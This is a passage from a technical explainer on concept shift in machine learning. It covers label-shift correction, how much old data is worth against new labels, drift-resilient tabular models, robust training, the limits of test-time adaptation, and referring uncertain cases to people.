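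| The labelling rule changed | Relabel old cases, or collect new labels | The new rule, or people who apply it |
| The relation drifts | Retrain on recent data | Labels that arrive quickly |
| A change may come that nobody can observe beforehand | Train for the worst plausible shift | Knowledge of what may change |
| The relation is unknown for some cases | Decline to predict for them | Someone else to decide |

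Recording a missing variable can make the old data valid again. In the food stamp example, the probability of receiving the benefit at a given income differed between the regions only because they had different shares of households with high medical bills. A model that uses medical bills as an input needs no new labels for the second region. Similarly, adding education restored accuracy in the census study. But if a team starts recording medical bills today, its old examples will still lack them.

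A new labelling rule is easier to handle if it is written down. When a legislature moves an income threshold, the agency can relabel its old data by recomputing eligibility for every household in its files. When a company redefines spam, people have to reread old emails to relabel them, but only the kinds that the new definition affects.

### Correcting for new label frequencies

Suppose that only the label frequencies have changed, so that P(Z|Y) is the same in training and at test. Bayes' rule gives

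P_test(y|z) = P_test(y) P(z|y) / P_test(z)

In training, likewise, P(z|y) = P_train(y|z) P_train(z) / P_train(y). Substituting this into the first equation gives

P_test(y|z) = P_train(y|z) × [P_test(y) / P_train(y)] × [P_train(z) / P_test(z)]

The last factor is the same for every label, so we can drop it, multiply each old probability by the ratio of new to old label frequency, and rescale the results to sum to one. Federici and colleagues give this rule.

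In the influenza example, the ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for influenza and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for its absence, so the odds of influenza rise ninefold. For a patient with a fever, this raises the probability from 50% to 90%, as calculated earlier. For a patient without one, the odds rise from 1:81 to 1:9, which raises the probability from 1.2% to 10%. The hospital can make this correction without retraining, using only the new frequency of influenza, which 100 randomly chosen test results would give to within about 10 percentage points.

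If P(Z|Y) is stable, unlabelled inputs can also be used to estimate the new frequencies of Y, as the share of patients with a fever was earlier. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) studies this setting. But if another virus causes the extra fevers, the correction makes the model less accurate. It raises the estimated probability of influenza given a fever from 50% to 90%, when the true figure is 18%. A few labels would reveal the mistake, because about nine of 20 patients without influenza would have a fever, rather than the two expected under the old P(Z|Y).

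The correction also depends on the quality of the original probabilities. If a model gives a label a probability of zero, multiplying it by a ratio leaves it at zero. The correction does nothing for the coloured digits, because both labels are as common at test as in training.

### How many new labels are old data worth?

If P(Z|Y) has changed too, the team needs new labels and has to decide what to do with the old ones. For example, if the probability of label 1 at a single value of Z has moved from 0.5 to 0.6, unlimited old data give an estimate of 0.5, with a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01. The average of m new labels is unbiased, so its expected squared error is its variance, 0.6 × 0.4/m = 0.24/m. With more than 24 new labels, the new labels alone therefore have a lower expected squared error than any amount of old data alone.

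A weighted average can beat both. If the new labels get weight w and the old estimate gets 1 − w, the expected squared error is

w² × 0.25/m + (1 − w)² × 0.01

With m new labels, the error is smallest at w = m/(m + 25), where it equals 0.25/(m + 25). Unlimited old data therefore reduce the error as much as 25 additional new labels would. With 25 new labels, the best weight is one half and the error is 0.005, half the error from using either source alone. With 1,000 new labels, the old data reduce the error by only 2%.

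If a label's probability has moved by δ from somewhere near 0.5, unlimited old data are worth about 0.25/δ² new labels for estimating it. That is 625 labels for a change of 0.02 and fewer than three for a change of 0.3. For red pictures in the coloured digits, the probability of label 0 fell from 0.85 to 0.1, so even one new label gives a lower average squared error (0.09) than all the old ones (0.56).

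Nobody knows δ beforehand, and the few new labels give only a rough estimate of it. Suppose a team with 25 new labels chooses equal weights because it expects a change of 0.1, but the probability has gone from 0.5 to 0.8. The error is then 0.024, almost four times the 0.006 that the new labels would have given alone. The calculation also applies to each value of Z separately. With a hundred values, 25 labels for each would mean 2,500, though fewer may be enough if the model can carry over what it learns about one value to another.

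When the relation drifts steadily, the same trade-off determines how far back the training data should go. Suppose a probability near 0.5 rises by 0.1 over every 1,000 cases. The average of the last k labels lags behind by about 0.00005k, so its expected squared error is roughly

(0.00005k)² + 0.25/k

The best choice is about 370 cases. Using 100 or 1,000 makes the error about two and a half times as large. After an abrupt change, by contrast, it makes sense to give little or no weight to cases from before the change, which requires a good estimate of when it happened.

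Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*, using prior-fitted networks like those that CALD monitors. These networks can be adapted just by replacing the old labelled examples in their input with new ones. On the two streams where the researchers varied the number of stored examples, keeping the most recent examples did as well as two more elaborate rules, to within 0.6 percentage points. A network called TabICL kept improving up to 1,000 examples on weather data, but on a stream with abrupt changes it was slightly more accurate with 500 (93.8%) than with 1,000 (93.5%).

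Delay in receiving labels can matter much more than the choice of rule. On a stream of smart-meter data, TabICL's accuracy was 90.6% when it received each new label immediately and 71.0% when it received labels in batches of 1,000. On weather data, the same delay lowered accuracy by only one point. Nobody knows what kind of shift these real streams contain, so the gains from recent data may not all come from tracking a changed P(Y|X).

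### Adapting with a few dozen labels

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, studied how much 32 new labels can help. They wrote each table row as text and had a language model turn it into 4,096 numbers (an embedding), hoping that the language model's general knowledge would partly make up for missing variables. They trained a small neural network on the embeddings, then continued training it on 32 labelled cases from the new state.

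The study is unusually large, with three prediction tasks from US census data, 7,650 pairs of states and 261,000 model configurations. It measures performance by the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and here gives both classes equal weight. On predicting public health insurance, the 32 labels raised the score by an average of 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs, and by 5.4 points on the 500 pairs with the strongest concept shift. On those 500 pairs, the adapted network also beat XGBoost by 2.2 points. This fits the calculation above, in which new labels help most when the relation has changed most.

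Without new labels for training, the embeddings were less dependable. On the 500 hardest pairs for each task, they raised the network's score by 2.4 points for income and 9.9 for residential mobility, but lowered it for health insurance. Adding Wikipedia's description of each state's economy helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

Zeng and colleagues used 64 labels from the new state in total, 32 for training and 32 to choose the settings. Compared with using all 64 to choose settings, this split was clearly better for mobility and insurance but only marginally better for income.

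They explain the results with a known bound for a model trained on a mixture of old and new data. Let β be the share of new examples and α the weight they receive. Compared with the best model of the same type,

extra test error ≤ noise × √(α²/β + (1−α)²/(1−β)) + 2(1−α) × (covariate shift + concept shift)

Here the concept shift is the lowest total error that any one model of that type can have on both distributions. With 20,000 old and 32 new examples, giving the new ones half the weight instead of none halves the shift terms but multiplies the noise by 12.5. Zeng and colleagues suspect that embeddings reduce the concept shift term, and they may be right. But they also assume that α, the weight on the new examples, is close to zero. The bound is then nearly the same with and without the 32 labels, so it can't explain why those labels helped.

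Later evidence leaves open how general the result is. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) notes that the embeddings all came from a single language model. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine networks pretrained for tables, without adaptation, on three of the TableShift tasks. They report that AUROC was 0.003 to 0.060 lower on shifted data, although some models improved slightly. Newer pretrained models have not removed the need for adaptation.

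### A model trained to expect drift

Drift-Resilient TabPFN attempts something more ambitious, which is to predict the next change from earlier ones without any labels from the new period. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, built it by changing the synthetic data on which a prior-fitted network is trained:

1. Draw a random causal model, in which each variable depends on its causes and some noise.
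2. Select a few of its connections, and let a second random model determine how their strengths change over time.
3. Generate a data set that spans several periods, and train the network to predict the labels of later periods from the examples of earlier ones.
4. Repeat this for about 30 million data sets.

For a real problem, the network receives the training examples with their dates. If a relation has strengthened every year, the network can extrapolate the trend.

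On 18 data sets, accuracy in later periods was 74.4%, versus 68.8% for the strongest competitor. Much of this gain came from the eight artificial data sets, where accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.4%. On the ten real ones, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.6% and AUROC barely changed (0.820 to 0.822). However, the model's probabilities were more reliable, as the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 8.3 to 6.2 points.

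Nguyen and colleagues later tested drift-resilient TabPFN on the 14 natural shifts they had used for CALD. On the shifted data, it was less accurate than standard TabPFN by 1.4 points on average, and by 2.2 points where the shift was harmful. These figures average over 15 results because one data set of tissue images counts twice.

The drop in accuracy was nearly the same for both models, averaging 21.9 points for the standard model and 21.6 for the drift-resilient one over the eight harmful results. Even this small improvement is misleading. On the forest data, the drop shrank from 83.5 to 67.1 points mostly because the drift-resilient model was less accurate on familiar data, at 77.7% compared with 90.4% for the standard model.

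The retest shows that the model is not a general remedy, but it is weak evidence about how the model handles drift over time, which it was designed for. Most of the shifts were between hospitals, image styles or groups of people. Only one, a bank's marketing calls before and after the financial crisis of autumn 2008, was clearly a change over time, and the two models scored within 0.1 points of each other on it. The standard model also appears to have been TabPFN v2.5, which is much newer than the version that Helli and colleagues modified.

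Verma and colleagues compared the drift-resilient version with the original TabPFN, which is a fairer comparison because the two have the same size and architecture. Averaged over nine streams, the drift-resilient version, which was trained on drifting data, reached 83.8% accuracy and the original 80.5%. Two newer networks without that training reached 86.0% and 86.9%. So training on drifting data seems to help, but general improvements in these networks have since helped more.

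### Training for the worst plausible shift

If a shift may happen before anyone can collect labels, a team can prepare with distributionally robust optimization (DRO). DRO minimizes the highest average loss across a set of distributions the team considers plausible, rather than the average loss on the training distribution.

To protect against concept shift, the set of test distributions used in robust training has to include changes in P(Y|X). If each probability of a binary label may move by up to δ in either direction, the best robust prediction under log loss is the value in that range closest to 0.5. For a probability of 0.85 and δ = 0.1, the robust prediction is 0.75. Compared with predicting 0.85, this raises expected log loss by 0.030 nats if nothing changes and lowers it by 0.034 nats if the probability falls to 0.75. With a decision threshold of 0.5, the predicted class is the same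 for both predictions.

This approach can fail when the changes are larger. In the coloured digits, the label probabilities for the four kinds of picture move by 0.6 to 0.7. If every probability may move by 0.7, each range includes 50%, so the robust model predicts 50% for every picture and is useless. A team that knows only that the relation may change a lot can't do any better.

A training method can do better with information about what may change. Group DRO, which minimizes the highest loss among recorded groups, would favour the digit if the groups were the four combinations of label and colour. As shown earlier, the digit has the higher worst-group accuracy, and the test distribution is a new mixture of these groups. If the groups were instead the two training environments, Group DRO would favour the colour, whose lowest accuracy across them is 80%.

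Predicting from the digit instead of the colour lowers training accuracy from 85% to 75%. This is worthwhile if the colours reverse, but otherwise the model remains less accurate. On real data, the loss of accuracy is often easier to find than the benefit. In the comparison by Reddy and colleagues, group DRO was slightly less accurate than ordinary training in both the original and the new environments. According to Helli and colleagues' summary of the TableShift results, robust methods sometimes slightly narrowed the accuracy gap between familiar and shifted data, but all of them lost accuracy on familiar data.

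### Why unlabelled inputs can't repair a pure concept shift

A common fix for covariate shift is to weight each training example by P_test(x)/P_train(x) and retrain. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) describes a version that estimates the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish training inputs from test inputs. Under pure concept shift, P(X) is unchanged, so every weight is 1 and retraining reproduces the old model.

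If the inputs change as well, reweighting can make matters worse. Weighting the coloured training digits by picture gives them the same mix of pictures as the test set but keeps their old labels, which reproduces the imagined test set from earlier. The colour's lead over the digit therefore grows from 10 to 21 points, although in the actual test set the colour is 65 points behind.

Test-time adaptation instead updates a deployed model on the unlabelled inputs it receives. According to *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026), most methods do this by minimizing entropy, which makes the model's predictions more confident. This can help when blur in a photograph lowers a model's confidence in a correct answer, but on the reversed colours it would raise confidence in answers that are mostly wrong. If the colour-only model's confidence rose from 85% to 99%, its accuracy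 would stay at 10% and its test error would rise from 1.40 to 3.82 nats.

Even a careful choice of when to adapt can fail if it is based only on unlabeled inputs. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) constructs two cases with the same P(X). Adapting lowers the expected loss from 0.56 to 0.25 in one case and raises it from 0.21 to 0.53 in the other. Any rule that uses only the inputs makes the same choice in both, so it is wrong at least half the time if the two cases are equally likely.

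An adaptation designed for one kind of shift can fail under another. Suppose the inputs are numbers, centred on 1 for positive cases and −1 for negative ones, with a variance of 1 within each class. At first both classes are equally common, and the best cut-off is 0. The average input then rises to 0.6, and a method that sets the cut-off at the average moves it to 0.6 too. If all inputs have risen by 0.6, this reduces the error rate from 20% to 16%. But the average would also rise to 0.6 if the share of positive cases had grown to 80%. The best cut-off would then be −0.69, and moving it up to 0.6 would raise the error rate from 16% to 29%. The label-frequency correction would have lowered it to 11%.

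Specialists acknowledge the restriction. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) covers only covariate shift. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) proposes asking for occasional labels because updating a model entirely without them can reinforce its mistakes.

### Declining to predict

Until a repair is ready, a model can pass some cases to a person. If an error is ten times as bad as a referral, the model should answer only when its probability of being wrong is below 10%.

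The usual way to apply this rule is to rely on the model's own confidence, which is unsafe under concept shift. Suppose the model that uses both colour and digit declines to answer whenever its confidence is below 70%. In training, it answers 67.5% of the pictures and gets 94% of those right. At test, it answers 30% and gets 25% of those right. This is better than the 10% it gets without declining, but worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

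It is safer to decide from recent labels which kinds of case to refer. The digit classifier's accuracy is 75% both before and after the shift, but at test it classifies only 25% of red low digits and green high digits correctly. If it refers these pictures, it still answers 70% of all pictures, with 96% accuracy. Ten labels from these two groups would be enough to notice the problem, since the classifier would get two or three right instead of about nine.

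The people who take over these cases also label them, and with enough labels the model can learn the new relation and resume answering. The other cases still need random checks, because the relation may change there next.
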